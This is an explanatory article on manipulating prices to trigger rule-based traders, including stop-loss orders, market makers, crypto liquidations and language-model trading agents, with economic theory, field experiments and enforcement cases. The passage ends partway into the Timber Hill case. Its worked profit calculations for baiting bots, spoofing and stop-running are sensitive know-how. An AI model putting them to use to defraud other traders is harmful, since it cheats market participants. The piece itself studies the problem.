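# Price manipulation aimed at automated traders with predictable rules

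## How automated traders are triggered and how prices are moved

Price manipulation aimed at automated traders means deliberately creating a market signal so that a program will trade on it, then profiting from that trade. It works against programs with predictable rules, many of which buy when a price rises past a set level, sell when it falls past another, or raise their asking price after each sale. These programs take their signals from public data, which anyone with money and an account can change by trading.

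A *rule-triggered trader* is a program that acts when a particular condition, its *trigger*, is met. A *bait* is a price move, order or trade that someone makes to set off another trader's trigger. Some kinds of bait, such as displaying orders that the sender means to cancel, are illegal, while others are hard to tell from ordinary trading. The formal theory of when manipulation is profitable dates back to the 1980s. The targets now include crypto exchanges, prediction markets and trading agents that run on large language models.

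### The order book and price impact

Most electronic exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, a list of waiting offers to buy and sell an asset at stated prices. Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010) estimated in *Limit order books* that more than half of the world's financial markets used one. A limit order waits in the book and names the worst price its owner will accept. A market order trades immediately against a waiting offer. The bid is the highest price among the waiting buy orders, and the ask is the lowest among the waiting sell orders. The spread is the gap between the bid and the ask, and the mid price is the point halfway between them. Depth is the quantity waiting near the current price.

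In an example from Gould and colleagues, the bid is $1.50, and buyers are waiting for two lots (a lot is the smallest quantity that can trade) at that price, one at $1.49 and more at $1.48. Someone who sells four lots at once receives $1.50 for the first two, $1.49 for the next and $1.48 for the last. The sale lowers the bid to $1.48, and this drop is its price impact. The impact depends on the size of the order and the depth of the market, so a trade that would not move the price of a large company's shares can move the price in a thin market, one with little depth, by several per cent.

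Limit orders waiting to be filled also move prices. If a new buyer in the same example offers $1.51 and nobody sells, the bid rises by a cent and the mid price goes from $1.515 to $1.52 without a trade. *The price impact of order book events* (2009) reports that, in market data, limit orders have an impact similar to that of market orders, though somewhat smaller, and that cancelling a buy order removes its upward pressure. A buyer who posts a limit order and then withdraws it spends almost nothing, whereas a market order means paying for the asset.

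### Programs that act on public signals

A market maker posts a buy order and a sell order at the same time and hopes to earn part of the spread. Its usual worry is that the people who trade against it know more than it does. Someone who buys from it at the ask may have good news about the asset, so a market-making program commonly raises both of its prices after it sells and lowers both after it buys. Because the trade itself triggers the change, a program that requotes by a fixed step will raise its prices after any sale, even if the buyer wants only to lift the bid and then sell to it.

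Other programs look at the waiting orders. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, in *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order Driven Markets*, measure order-book imbalance as

ρ = (V_b − V_a) / (V_b + V_a),

where V_b is the volume waiting at the bid and V_a the volume waiting at the ask. With 8,000 shares at the bid and 2,000 at the ask, ρ is 0.6. They count a book as buy-heavy when ρ is above one third and as sell-heavy when it is below minus one third. In Nasdaq data for October 2017, market orders to buy Intel shares arrived at 0.270 per second in a buy-heavy book, about one every four seconds, and at 0.047 per second in a sell-heavy book, about one every 21 seconds. Their explanation is that some traders expect the price to rise and hurry to buy first. Earlier trade-by-trade work on Nasdaq, which *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book* (2015) reviews, had found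 the same pattern both in purchases and in the direction of the next price move.

The pattern does not hold for all eight stocks that Cartea and colleagues tabulate. Buyers of Amazon, Google and Baidu were more active when the book was sell-heavy, though the difference ranged from slight to clear. These three stocks also have the fewest shares waiting at the best prices, so a single order can swing the ratio, which makes it less informative. The figures count orders without identifying who sent them, so they don't show how much of the response came from programs.

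A stop-loss order is the simplest rule and the most common among private investors. *Understanding Order Types*, a bulletin the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) updated in August 2026, explains that the order becomes a market order when the market reaches a stop price named by the investor. The stop price triggers the sale but does not guarantee the price the seller will get. In a thin market, the sale uses up the waiting buy orders, pushes the price lower, and may trigger the next investor's stop. Some brokers and exchanges compare the stop price with the last sale price, and others with quoted prices. The difference matters to a manipulator because one small trade can change the last sale price, while a displayed order can change a quote.

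Automatic triggers are harsher on crypto exchanges, whose main product is the perpetual future, a contract that follows the price of an asset, never expires, and lets a trader take a large position with a small deposit of collateral. A trader who deposits $1,000 to hold $10,000 of bitcoin loses the whole deposit after a 10% fall, so the exchange's liquidation system closes the position earlier, at a threshold fixed in its rulebook. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) describes how one liquidation can lead to others. When the price crosses the threshold, the exchange sells at whatever price it can get, which pushes the market down and carries other accounts across their own thresholds. On 10 October 2025, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions in about 1.6 million accounts within a few hours. An announcement of American tariffs on Chinese goods set off the fall without any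 need for a manipulator, but the thresholds would have worked the same way after a deliberate push. Traders can often learn the thresholds easily. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) notes that Hyperliquid, one of the largest venues for these contracts, publishes its liquidation rules and runs them on a system whose state anyone can read.

Some bots compare the prices of the same asset, or of two closely related assets, on two venues. If a contract costs 60 cents on one venue and 64 on the other, the bot buys at 60 and sells at 64, on the assumption that the gap is a mistake and will close. Other bots set their quotes on a smaller venue by copying the price on a larger one. In both designs, a trade on one venue triggers a trade on the other.

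Language-model trading agents are the newest group. The model reads market data as text and writes back a decision, which ordinary software carries out. Many of these agents attach predictable one-line rules to their positions. In October 2025 Nof1, a company that tests AI models in live markets, gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Hyperliquid in a contest called Alpha Arena. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, every order came with a profit target, a stop and a condition that would void the plan. In one trade Anthropic's Claude bought bitcoin at about $108,026 with a target of $111,000 and a stop at $106,361. It reviewed the position 443 times over nearly 16 hours and kept to the plan each time, until the price crossed the target and the software sold. Visitors to Nof1's public site could read the messages sent to and from the models,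 which listed the open positions and their exit prices.

Larger records show similar habits. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, found that agents on their company's platform stated a stop and a target in about 83% of entries. Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, studied four agents run by their own firm, Hygentra. All 2,627 closed positions declared a stop and a target, and 97.5% of the gross loss stayed within the declared stops. Most of those trades were simulated against live prices, so they are weak evidence of what happens to a stop when a real sale meets a thin order book. The firm presents the 97.5% figure as proof of discipline, which it is, but it also means that an outsider who learned the stops would know, almost every time, where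 the agents would sell. Li, Laryea and Ihlamur (2026), in *Optimal Stop-Loss and Take-Profit Parameterization for Autonomous Trading Agent Swarm*, add that developers of crypto trading systems often leave exits to fixed rules that they rarely test systematically.

The information an agent is shown can also trigger trades. On the platform that Barton and colleagues studied, agents received a list of "movers" that included the three coins with the largest price gains. Agents picked the third-ranked coin about 1.75 times as often as the unseen fourth, although the two had similar market positions. In an earlier contest by the same company, in which every agent ran on the same model, 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour. Neither result involved a manipulator, but they suggest that agents would buy a coin that someone had pushed up the rankings.

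### Four ways to produce a false signal

The most direct method is to make real trades in a thin market. The manipulator buys, which raises the price, then sells to the programs that buy when prices rise. Regulators call this momentum ignition. The manipulator can also do the reverse, selling until the price falls far enough to trigger stop-loss orders and liquidations, then buying from the forced sellers. Because every trade is genuine, the purpose is hard to prove, but the manipulator pays the price impact of each trade and may be left with an unwanted position if nobody follows.

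Spoofing avoids most of that expense. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang and Wellman, 2017) describes the usual sequence: the spoofer posts large buy orders that suggest strong demand, places a real sell order, and cancels the buy orders as soon as the real one has traded. A spoofer who wants to buy at a low price posts false sell orders instead. American law has banned spoofing by name since 2010. Layering is a form of spoofing that spreads several false orders over the book, and a 2026 annex from the Council of the EU treats the two together, as orders on one side of the book that serve a trade on the other and are then removed. Wang and Wellman point out that spoofing can work only to the extent that other traders use the order book to make decisions, so a program that ignores waiting orders is immune. They add that enforcement is difficult because honest traders cancel orders all the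 time, and the offence depends on intent. The spoofer takes one market risk, which is that somebody may trade with the false orders before they are cancelled.

In wash trading, one person or a group of partners takes both sides of a trade. The law firm King & Spalding's *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement* defines wash trades as transactions that look like purchases and sales but carry no market risk and leave the trader's position unchanged. *Preventing Market Abuse*, from the education site Futures Fundamentals, says they create "false price and volume signals". The trades cost nothing apart from fees. They affect programs that treat heavy volume as a sign of interest, and any list that ranks assets by volume, as part of the "movers" list did. A wash trade at the right price may also trigger a stop-loss order that depends on the last sale.

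The remaining method is to move an outside price that the target relies on, rather than the price in the target's own market. Many contracts pay according to a settlement price from another market. A prediction market, for example, may sell a contract that pays $1 if bitcoin is above a certain level at noon on a named exchange. Programs on a blockchain cannot read outside prices directly, so they depend on an oracle, a data feed that reports them. Someone with a large position in the contract can profit overall despite briefly losing money on the outside market, because the loss depends on that market's depth and the profit depends on the size of the position. Averaging makes the manipulation more expensive. If the contract uses a time-weighted average price over 30 minutes, raising the price by 1% for one minute raises the average by only about 0.03%, and the manipulator has to hold the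 price up for most of the half hour to raise the average by close to 1%.

### What the bait must earn

Suppose a manipulator owns 500 shares, bought at 10.00 each, in a thin market where a bot buys whenever the price climbs quickly. To bait the bot with real trades, the manipulator buys 300 more shares, 100 each at 10.00, 10.05 and 10.10. If the bot responds, it buys all 800 shares at an average of 10.30, and the manipulator makes a profit of 225. If it doesn't, the manipulator has to sell to other buyers. Selling 800 shares uses up enough of their orders to bring the average price down to 9.85, and the manipulator loses 135.

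| | Shares | Average price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening position | 500 | 10.00 | 5,000 |
| Bait purchases | 300 | 10.05 | 3,015 |
| Full cost | 800 | 10.02 | 8,015 |
| Sale to the bot | 800 | 10.30 | 8,240 (gain 225) |
| Sale without the bot | 800 | 9.85 | 7,880 (loss 135) |

The bot's reaction is worth 360 to the manipulator, the difference between the two sales. The manoeuvre costs 135 if nobody reacts. So if the bot reacts with probability *p*, the expected profit is 360*p* − 135, which is positive only when *p* is above 135/360, or 37.5%. In general, the expected gain from the reaction must exceed the cost of producing the signal:

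*p* × *R* > *C*,

where *R* is what the reaction adds and *C* is the cost when it fails to come.

The manipulator in this example profits from knowing how the bot behaves, with no information about the company and no better forecast of its value than anyone else. If the shares go back to 10.00 afterwards, the bot has overpaid by 240, of which the manipulator receives 225 and the people who sold the 300 bait shares receive 15. On average, the manoeuvre loses 45 if the bot reacts 25% of the time, makes 45 at 50% and makes 189 at 90%, so each extra percentage point adds 3.60. A published threshold, a visible stop or a crowd of agents on the same model all raise the reaction rate *p*, and a limit on how much the bot may buy at once would reduce the manipulator's gain *R* when it reacts.

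Costs change the answer just as much. A fee of one cent a share on the 300 purchases and 800 sales adds 11 to the cost and raises the break-even response rate to about 41%. A bait that cost 15 instead of 135 and drew the same reaction would be profitable if the bot responded a little over 4% of the time. This is why cheap signals such as spoof orders are attractive even against programs that seldom respond to them. The larger cost of spoofing is legal. Cartea and colleagues include the expected fine in the trader's calculation, and in their model the trader spoofs less as the expected fine grows and stops entirely once it is large enough.

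## Early theory and field tests of price manipulation, 1985–2009

A manipulator who buys shares in a thin market as bait for trading bots loses money if no bot then buys them. Between 1985 and 2009, many economists came to see such a loss as the normal result of manipulation by trading alone. American law already covered some other methods. According to Allen and Gale's *Stock Price Manipulation* (1992), the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 banned the release of false information about a firm and barred managers from selling their own firm's shares short, that is, selling borrowed shares to profit from a fall. The remaining case was a trader who had no inside knowledge, spread no rumours, and only bought and sold.

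### The round-trip argument

Buying raises a price and selling lowers it, so a manipulator who has bought shares pushes the price back down when selling them to take a profit. Suppose a share is priced at 10.00 in a market where every 100 shares bought raise the price by 0.05 and every 100 sold lower it by 0.05. The manipulator buys 200 shares in two equal lots, at 10.05 and 10.10, then sells them in two equal lots, at 10.05 and 10.00. The purchases cost 2,015 and the sales bring in 2,005, so the manipulator loses 10 and the price returns to 10.00.

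In general, if each share traded moves the price by λ, a series of trades q₁, q₂, … that adds up to zero loses, on average,

(λ/2) × (q₁² + q₂² + …).

Here λ is 0.0005 and the four squares add up to 40,000, which gives the loss of 10. Splitting the order into smaller pieces shrinks the loss towards zero but never turns it into a gain.

The proportional price response comes from Albert Kyle's 1985 model. In it, one insider knows what the asset is worth, other people trade for unrelated reasons, and market makers see only the total of all orders. The market makers raise the price in proportion to net buying because some of it may come from the insider. In 1995, Fischer Black conjectured that an uninformed trader could profit in Kyle's market by pretending to be the insider. Huberman and Stanzl disproved this in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (2004).

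Their main result is more general and concerns price manipulation, which they define as a round trip (a series of purchases and sales that adds up to zero) with a positive expected profit. They separate a trade's temporary impact, which affects only the price of that trade, from its permanent impact, which carries over to later prices. If the formula for permanent impact stays the same over time, only a linear one rules out manipulation, so twice the quantity must move the price twice as far, and a sale must lower it exactly as far as an equal purchase raises it. The temporary impact can take many other shapes.

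The proof gives a profitable round trip for every other formula. If purchases move the price more than sales do, a trader can buy equal lots for *m* periods and sell them over the next *m*. The gain from the difference grows with *m*² while the costs grow only with *m*, so a long enough series makes money. If large trades move the price less than proportionately, the trader can buy in small lots and sell in large ones. For example, suppose 100 shares move the price by 0.05 and 400 move it by 0.10. Eight purchases of 100 shares take the price from 10.00 to 10.40 and cost 8,180. Two sales of 400 shares, at 10.30 and 10.20, bring in 8,200. Doubling the number of trades of each size raises the profit from 20 to 200.

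This was hard to reconcile with several studies of real markets, which had estimated curved or lopsided impact. Huberman and Stanzl checked three published estimates and found that each implied a profitable manipulation. They argued that either the markets were open to manipulation, or the studies had mistaken temporary impact for permanent impact or ignored changes in liquidity over time. Later work favours the second explanation. In real data, the impact of a large order grows roughly with the square root of its size, so an order four times as large has about twice the effect. Donier, Bonart and colleagues (2014), in *A fully consistent, minimal model for non-linear market impact*, built a model that reproduces this pattern and proved that it allows no profitable round trip.

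The linear rule prevents manipulation only while liquidity stays fairly steady. In an example from Huberman and Stanzl, the price starts at 10, and each unit bought in the first two periods raises it by 1, but trades in the third period do not move it. A trader buys one unit at 11 and another at 12, sells both at 12, and gains 1. Whenever liquidity rises quickly enough, a trader can push the price up beforehand and sell afterwards at a profit.

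### Models in which manipulation pays

Allen and Gale found a way around the argument without assuming that the other traders are foolish. For a round trip to be profitable, the sale must push the price down by less than the purchase pushed it up, which can happen if the purchase changes what other investors believe. Suppose a share is worth 12 if a large buyer has discovered good news and 10 otherwise. Investors who notice a large buyer, and think it 70% likely that the buyer is informed, will pay up to 11.40. An uninformed buyer who bought near 10 can sell to them at that price, as long as informed buyers sometimes sell at that stage too, so that the sale reveals nothing. The investors gain 0.60 a share 70% of the time and lose 1.40 the other 30%, so they break even on average.

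The strategy limits itself because investors will pay less for the chance that a buyer is informed as uninformed buyers become more common. If they think there is only a 20% chance that the buyer is informed, they will pay no more than 10.40. Huberman and Stanzl add that Allen and Gale's model also caps how much traders can trade, which is why the manipulation does not wreck the market.

Allen and Gorton (1991), in *Stock Price Manipulation, Market Microstructure and Asymmetric Information*, started from a difference between buyers and sellers. People who need cash may have to sell at a bad moment, while uninformed buyers can usually choose when to trade and do best by trading together. At other times, a purchase is more likely than a sale to come from an insider, so it moves the price further. Huberman and Stanzl later showed that this lopsided impact can be exploited.

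### Cancelled bets and random trades

Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, tested whether racetrack bettors follow large bets that aren't based on information. Racetrack odds depend on how the crowd divides its money among the horses, so a large bet shortens a horse's odds and may suggest that the bettor is informed. Camerer placed bets of $500 and $1,000, cancelled them before the race, and compared each horse with a control horse that had started at similar odds. The bets visibly moved the odds and drew slightly more money to the chosen horses, but the net effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. Camerer's explanation was that some bettors took the bets as information, others did not, and their reactions roughly cancelled out.

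The design resembles spoofing, since Camerer placed bets that appeared on the board and then cancelled them at no cost. According to Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, he cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes, and their effect disappeared within about 20. The test may have been too easy for the bettors, however, because a large early bet is weak evidence of inside knowledge. Most racetrack money arrives just before the start, and a real insider would wait until then to avoid attracting attention.

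Rhode and Strumpf (2006) make that objection in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, and they ran their own test during the 2000 US presidential campaign. They used the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university exchange that limits each trader to a stake of $500. One contract paid out on the candidate who won the most votes, and another paid according to a candidate's share of the vote. Rhode and Strumpf used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which party each trade would favour, so the trades carried no information. They traded on 11 occasions, about ten days apart, and spent a total of $3,116, roughly 2% of the market's total volume. A typical trade in the vote-share contract was larger than an average day's volume. They traded late in the evening, when few people were watching and nobody could easily check for news, which should have helped the effect last.

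Rhode and Strumpf's trades moved prices by an average of 4% in the first half hour. Half of that change disappeared within two hours and all of it within twelve. Trades in the second half of the campaign moved prices by 8%, of which about 4% remained after five hours and took a day to disappear. The effects of trading both contracts at once also lasted about a day. When Rhode and Strumpf traded only one contract, the price of the other moved by about half a per cent, which suggests that traders did not mistake the price change for news. However, the experiment covered 11 occasions in a single election, so it could easily have missed a small lasting effect, and Rasooly and Rozzi found longer-lasting effects in a much larger field experiment.

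### Suspected manipulation of election markets

Rhode and Strumpf also examined other people's attempts to move prices. On 15 October 2004, one investor's sales on the betting exchange TradeSports drove the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10, on a scale of 0 to 100, in three minutes. Three minutes after the selling stopped, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. A seller who bought back immediately would have lost more than 10%. A month earlier, heavy selling had cut the price by 13 points, and the market took about 45 minutes to recover. An immediate buyback in that case could have earned at most about 4%.

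The October selling may not have been meant to make a profit. It involved about $20,000 and received wide press coverage, including in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost about $200,000.

An older record comes from New York, where brokers and party operatives bet openly on elections from 1880 to 1944. Rhode and Strumpf collected 3,701 quoted odds and 46 public charges of manipulation from newspapers. Twenty-seven of the charges concerned either wash bets between confederates or bluffs, offers that the bettor withdrew when someone accepted. Bluffing closely resembles modern spoofing, and contemporaries called it the "Old Tammany Trick", after the Democratic organisation that dominated city politics. The bluffs and wash bets had little or no effect on the odds.

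Alleged manipulation with real money coincided with larger price moves. In presidential races, the Democrat's price rose by about 0.12, on a scale of 0 to 1, around an alleged Democratic push, and fell back sharply on the second day. When Rhode and Strumpf added state and city races, part of the rise remained after five days. They could not rule out that real news had caused some of these moves.

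Hansen, Schmidt and Strobel (2004), in *Manipulation in political stock markets*, report evidence of manipulation in two markets on the 1999 Berlin state election. They were concerned that people sometimes treat such markets as a substitute for opinion polls, which gives a party's supporters a reason to buy its contracts even at a loss. Rasooly and Rozzi object to historical studies of this kind because nobody knows what the price would have been without the manipulation, which makes it hard to tell whether an attempt succeeded.

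### How a manipulator can improve accuracy

Laboratory experiments can measure how accurate prices are because the experimenter knows the asset's true value. In an experiment that Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter reported in 2006, traders held partial clues to that value, and some also earned more if the price was high. Those traders bid too much, but the others expected this and discounted their orders, and prices were as accurate as they were without the incentive. This evidence now looks weaker because the design followed a 1988 experiment by Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder, and *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) reports that a larger replication of the 1988 experiment largely failed, although markets with a different mix of features did combine the traders' clues.

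Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, added to Kyle's model a manipulator who wants the price to be near a private target. If other traders know the manipulator's average target, they allow for it, and it has no effect on the price. They cannot predict the rest of the manipulator's trading, which works like the random orders in Kyle's model and gives informed traders more to trade against.

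In the simplest version of Kyle's model, an insider's expected profit is

½ × σ_v × σ_u,

where σ_v is the standard deviation of the asset's value and σ_u that of the random trading. If σ_v is $2 and σ_u is 1,000 shares, the insider expects to earn $1,000, and if σ_u doubles, the insider expects $2,000. Someone who has to spend $1,500 on research to learn the value will do it only in the second case. A manipulator with an unpredictable target can therefore make research worthwhile, and the extra informed trading can bring the average price closer to the truth. The manipulator pays for the improvement through trading losses.

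### What the optimistic conclusion assumes

These results depend on other traders being able to tell that the price is wrong. In Iowa, traders had opinion polls and a second contract on the same vote. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that racetrack bettors, who see similar races again and again, broadly agree on what the odds should be. A newly issued token or an obscure contract offers no such reference, and a trader who can see only the price may reasonably mistake a manipulated price move for a response to news.

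The traders who notice the error also need enough money to correct it. The Iowa limit of $500 restrained a manipulator as much as the people trading against one. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011), a later laboratory experiment, found that well-funded manipulators could destroy the accuracy of prices. Porter had also worked on the 2006 markets, which gave the opposite result when manipulators had less to spend. Rhode and Strumpf note that the markets they studied were all large, with few possible outcomes and traders who disagreed, and they leave open whether the results would hold elsewhere.

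The round-trip argument also includes only the profit on the asset itself, so it does not cover a manipulator who loses money on the round trip but holds a larger position in a contract that pays on the asset's price. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found evidence of this strategy in contracts that pay on the price of bitcoin. Holders of these contracts can move that price much more easily than holders of election contracts can move votes.

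### A trader bound by a fixed rule

The assumption that other traders can tell when the price is wrong fails when one of them trades on a fixed rule, even in a market with linear price impact. Suppose a bot buys 200 shares whenever the share price rises from 10.00 to 10.10. The manipulator makes the same four trades as before, but the bot now buys between the second and third.

| Step | Price without the bot | Price with the bot |
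|---|---|---|
| Manipulator buys 100 shares | 10.05 | 10.05 |
| Manipulator buys 100 shares | 10.10 | 10.10 |
| Bot buys 200 shares | – | 10.20 |
| Manipulator sells 100 shares | 10.05 | 10.15 |
| Manipulator sells 100 shares | 10.00 | 10.10 |
| Manipulator's result | loss of 10 | gain of 10 |

Every trade still moves the price by the same amount per share, so the market passes Huberman and Stanzl's test. The manipulator's profit comes from the bot's purchase, which the manipulator can time. The manipulator breaks even if the bot buys 100 shares and gains on every additional share the bot buys. If the price later returns to 10.00, the bot has lost 40, of which 10 goes to the manipulator and 30 to the market makers.

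A trader who believed the share was worth 10.00 would have sold at 10.20 and helped undo the push. The bot buys at 10.10 whatever the reason for the rise. In Allen and Gale's terms, it trades as though every large buyer were informed, and until someone rewrites the rule, its response does not weaken as false pushes become more common. If many bots run the same rule, their reactions do not cancel out in the way Camerer thought bettors' reactions did at the racetrack.

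Human traders can be almost as predictable as automated ones. Camerer (2008), in *Asset market manipulation*, mentions a suggestion that many Nasdaq stocks had violent daily swings in the late 1990s because speculators pushed up thinly traded shares, knowing that day traders would chase the trend and buy from them at higher prices.

*Dynamic Arbitrage from Price-Based Risk Constraints* (Nicolai and Risteska, 2025) analyzes the general case of investors whose rules depend on past prices, such as a fund that must sell when measured volatility rises. A trader can push the price sharply one way and back, which raises measured volatility but leaves the price almost unchanged, and the fund then has to sell at a predictable time. The paper extends Huberman and Stanzl's test to include this forced trading and applies it to simulated markets. When the funds' holdings equalled one day's average trading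 volume, 66.8% of the simulated market states allowed a profitable round trip. The paper cautiously estimates the safe limit on holdings at about a sixth of a day's volume. These results come from a model and not from observed attacks, but they show that a market can satisfy Huberman and Stanzl's 2004 condition and still allow profitable manipulation.

A price push meant to bait a trading program has to last only until the program trades. Rhode and Strumpf instead tested whether a push could distort a forecast for long, and concluded that it usually could not. But the Iowa pushes still had half their effect after two hours, and even the Bush contract stayed down for several minutes, long enough for a program that checks the price every second to trade many times.

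## Trading against known triggers: stop-loss orders and the Timber Hill case, 1987–2014

Large investors were already trading by fixed rules in the 1980s. One method, portfolio insurance, was designed to cap a fund's losses by selling more and more as share prices fell and buying again as they rose. It can protect a fund that uses it alone, but when many funds use it, their sales push prices down, which triggers more sales.

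On 19 October 1987 the American stock market fell by more than a fifth. The Brady Report, the official inquiry into the crash, blamed part of the fall on "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) highlights the inquiry's finding that hedge funds, investment banks and some pension funds expected the insurers to keep selling and sold ahead of them. Their sales lowered prices further and forced the insurers to sell again.

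Investors who knew nothing about the insurers may have made the fall worse. According to Osler's *Stop-Loss Orders and Price Cascades in Currency Markets* (2002), theorists who studied the crash argued that such investors could mistake automatic sales for sales by people with bad news, and sell too.

### Where currency stop-loss orders cluster

Stop-loss orders can trigger one another in the same way, and currency traders use them heavily. Osler obtained 9,655 orders, worth more than $55 billion, from the books of the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) for August 1999 to April 2000. About 43% were stop-loss orders. The rest were take-profit orders, which close a position once it has gained a set amount. Take-profit orders trade against the price move that triggers them, for example by selling after a rise, while stop-loss orders add to the move.

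Customers favoured round numbers. Almost 10% of all orders were placed at a rate ending in 00, such as 123.00 yen to the dollar. The stop-loss orders that the bank executed tended to sit just beyond the round number, so the rate had to cross it first. Of the executed stop-loss orders to buy, 14.3% were placed at a rate whose last two digits were between 01 and 10, and only 6.9% at a rate ending between 90 and 99. Anyone who knows this habit can guess roughly where the triggers are without seeing the orders.

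Osler then used minute-by-minute quotes from January 1996 to April 1998 to check whether exchange rates move faster after crossing round numbers than after crossing arbitrary rates, drawn from thousands of randomly chosen sets. In the 15 minutes after crossing a round number, the dollar moved against the German mark by an average of 0.061%, compared with 0.054% after crossing an arbitrary rate. The average was larger for round numbers in 51 of 58 ten-day periods, and the differences for the yen and the pound were in the same direction. The difference for the mark is consistent but small, at 0.007%, or $700 before costs on a $10 million position.

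Osler tested whether stop-loss orders trigger one another in waves by comparing them with take-profit orders, which cannot do so. Exchange rates moved further after crossing a round number, where stop-loss orders dominate, than after turning back at one, where take-profit orders dominate. Most of the differences remained statistically significant for up to two hours but not for days.

The evidence is indirect, since the orders date from a later period than the quotes and Osler inferred the presence of stop-loss orders from the round numbers. Osler thought two other explanations, central bank intervention and chaotic price behaviour, were unlikely, but accepted that statistics could not prove the cause. A simulation can vary the orders directly. In *The Role of Stop-Loss Orders in Market Efficiency and Stability*, Liston, Gretton and Lensky added stop-loss orders to a simulated market built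 on historical order-book data, which made prices more volatile and created the potential for cascades.

Traders described such cascades at the time. On 7 March 2002 the dollar fell by more than 3% against the yen, and Deutsche Bank reported waves of stop-loss selling as the rate broke 130.50 and then 130. Once below 129.80, the rate dropped to 129.40 within seconds. Traders called it "running the stops" when someone set off a series of these orders on purpose. Osler reported this as market lore and did not test it.

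### Trading ahead of a forced sale

Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model explains how a trader can profit from someone else's forced sale. A few large traders hold a risky asset alongside long-term investors, who will hold more of it only at a lower price and do not try to predict price swings. The price at any moment is

p = μ − λ(S − X),

where μ is what the asset should eventually pay, S is the total supply, X is the amount the large traders hold between them, and λ is the price impact of each unit they trade. Each large trader can hold only a limited amount, so they cannot simply buy until the price reaches μ. At a known moment one of them gets into financial trouble and has to sell everything, and the others find out.

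In the model, the other traders sell at the same time and buy back later, though they could buy the asset cheaply and limit the price drop. Suppose the price is 10.00 and λ is 0.0005, so that trading 100 shares moves the price by 0.05. A fund has to sell 400 shares in lots of 100, and a predator sells 200 shares alongside it.

| Trade of 100 shares | Price without the predator | Price with the predator |
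|---|---|---|
| Predator sells | – | 9.95 |
| Fund sells | 9.95 | 9.90 |
| Predator sells | – | 9.85 |
| Fund sells | 9.90 | 9.80 |
| Fund sells | 9.85 | 9.75 |
| Fund sells | 9.80 | 9.70 |
| Predator buys back | – | 9.75 |
| Predator buys back | – | 9.80 |

The predator receives 1,980 and pays 1,955, for a profit of 25. The fund receives 3,915 for shares worth 4,000 on paper, instead of the 3,950 it would have received in an orderly sale that others didn't know about. The price falls to 9.70 before recovering to 9.80, where it would have ended anyway.

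Without the fund's sales, the predator would have lost 10 on the same round trip, as Huberman and Stanzl's argument implies. Brunnermeier and Pedersen distinguish predatory trading from most manipulation on this basis, since the predator profits from the price impact of the victim's trades, not its own. The two overlap when the predator also causes the forced sale. In the model, predators can push the price down until a solvent trader has to sell, and the fall can then drive other traders into distress. Predation is profitable when the market is illiquid and the distressed trader's position is large compared with what the other large traders can buy. It is most intense when there are few predators.

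The two papers disagree in part about secrecy. Osler argues that if stop-loss orders were public and speculators had unlimited money, they would know that the selling carried no information and would buy, cutting the cascade short. Brunnermeier and Pedersen assume limited money and treat the risk of predation as an argument against very strict disclosure rules. A published trigger is therefore safer in a deep market, where many traders can afford to buy from the forced seller, than in a thin one.

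### Banks that tried to trigger their clients' orders

A bank that accepts a stop-loss order knows the client's trigger exactly. On 11 November 2014, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined Citibank, HSBC, JPMorgan, RBS and UBS a total of £1.1 billion for failing to control their currency traders between January 2008 and October 2013. Among other misconduct, the traders had tried to set off their own clients' stop-loss orders.

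The FCA's *Final Notice* (2014) to HSBC explains how a bank can profit from a client's stop-loss order. Suppose a client asks the bank to buy €10 million if the euro rises to $1.3050. The bank's traders buy €10 million in the market at an average of $1.3035, and their buying helps push the rate to $1.3050. That triggers the order, and the bank sells the euros to the client at $1.3050 for a profit of $15,000. The client has bought at a moment the bank chose, and might otherwise never have bought. The traders take some risk, because the bank is left holding the euros if the rate does not reach $1.3050.

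The traders discussed this in chat rooms with traders at other banks and shared the size, direction and trigger of clients' orders. One HSBC trader was "just about to slam some stops". A colleague who was asked whether a client's stop-loss orders were a nuisance called them "free money". According to the FCA's *Final Notice* to RBS, an RBS trader urged a trader at another firm to trigger a client's order, writing "HIT IT" and adding that he was out of bullets himself. The FCA's *Final Notice* to Citibank quotes a trader who "went for a stop".

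The messages are strong evidence of intent, but they do not show how often the attempts worked. The regulator reported that HSBC made about $162,000 from one attempt to move a benchmark exchange rate, but gave no profit figure for the bank's stop-loss attempts. The fines also covered attempts to manipulate benchmarks and leaks of confidential information. Formally, the fines were for poor controls, because no specific rules governed the currency market where the trading took place.

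### How the Timber Hill program set its prices

Unlike the bank traders, whose clients had told them the triggers, two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, had to work theirs out. Larsen traded for a living, and Veiby, according to the shipping newspaper TradeWinds, was paying his way through business school. They did not know each other, but between November 2007 and March 2008 both discovered the same flaw in a program belonging to Timber Hill, a unit of the American firm Interactive Brokers.

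The program was a market maker on the Oslo stock exchange and kept orders in the market for most of the day. The two men traded against it in the B shares of Hafslund, an energy company, and Odfjell, a shipping company, and in shares of Wilh. Wilhelmsen, another shipping company. Few other people traded these shares. The program's flaw was that it moved both of its prices after every trade by an amount that did not depend on the trade's size. Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper that the system was "fairly obvious" after a few trades against it, Information Age reported.

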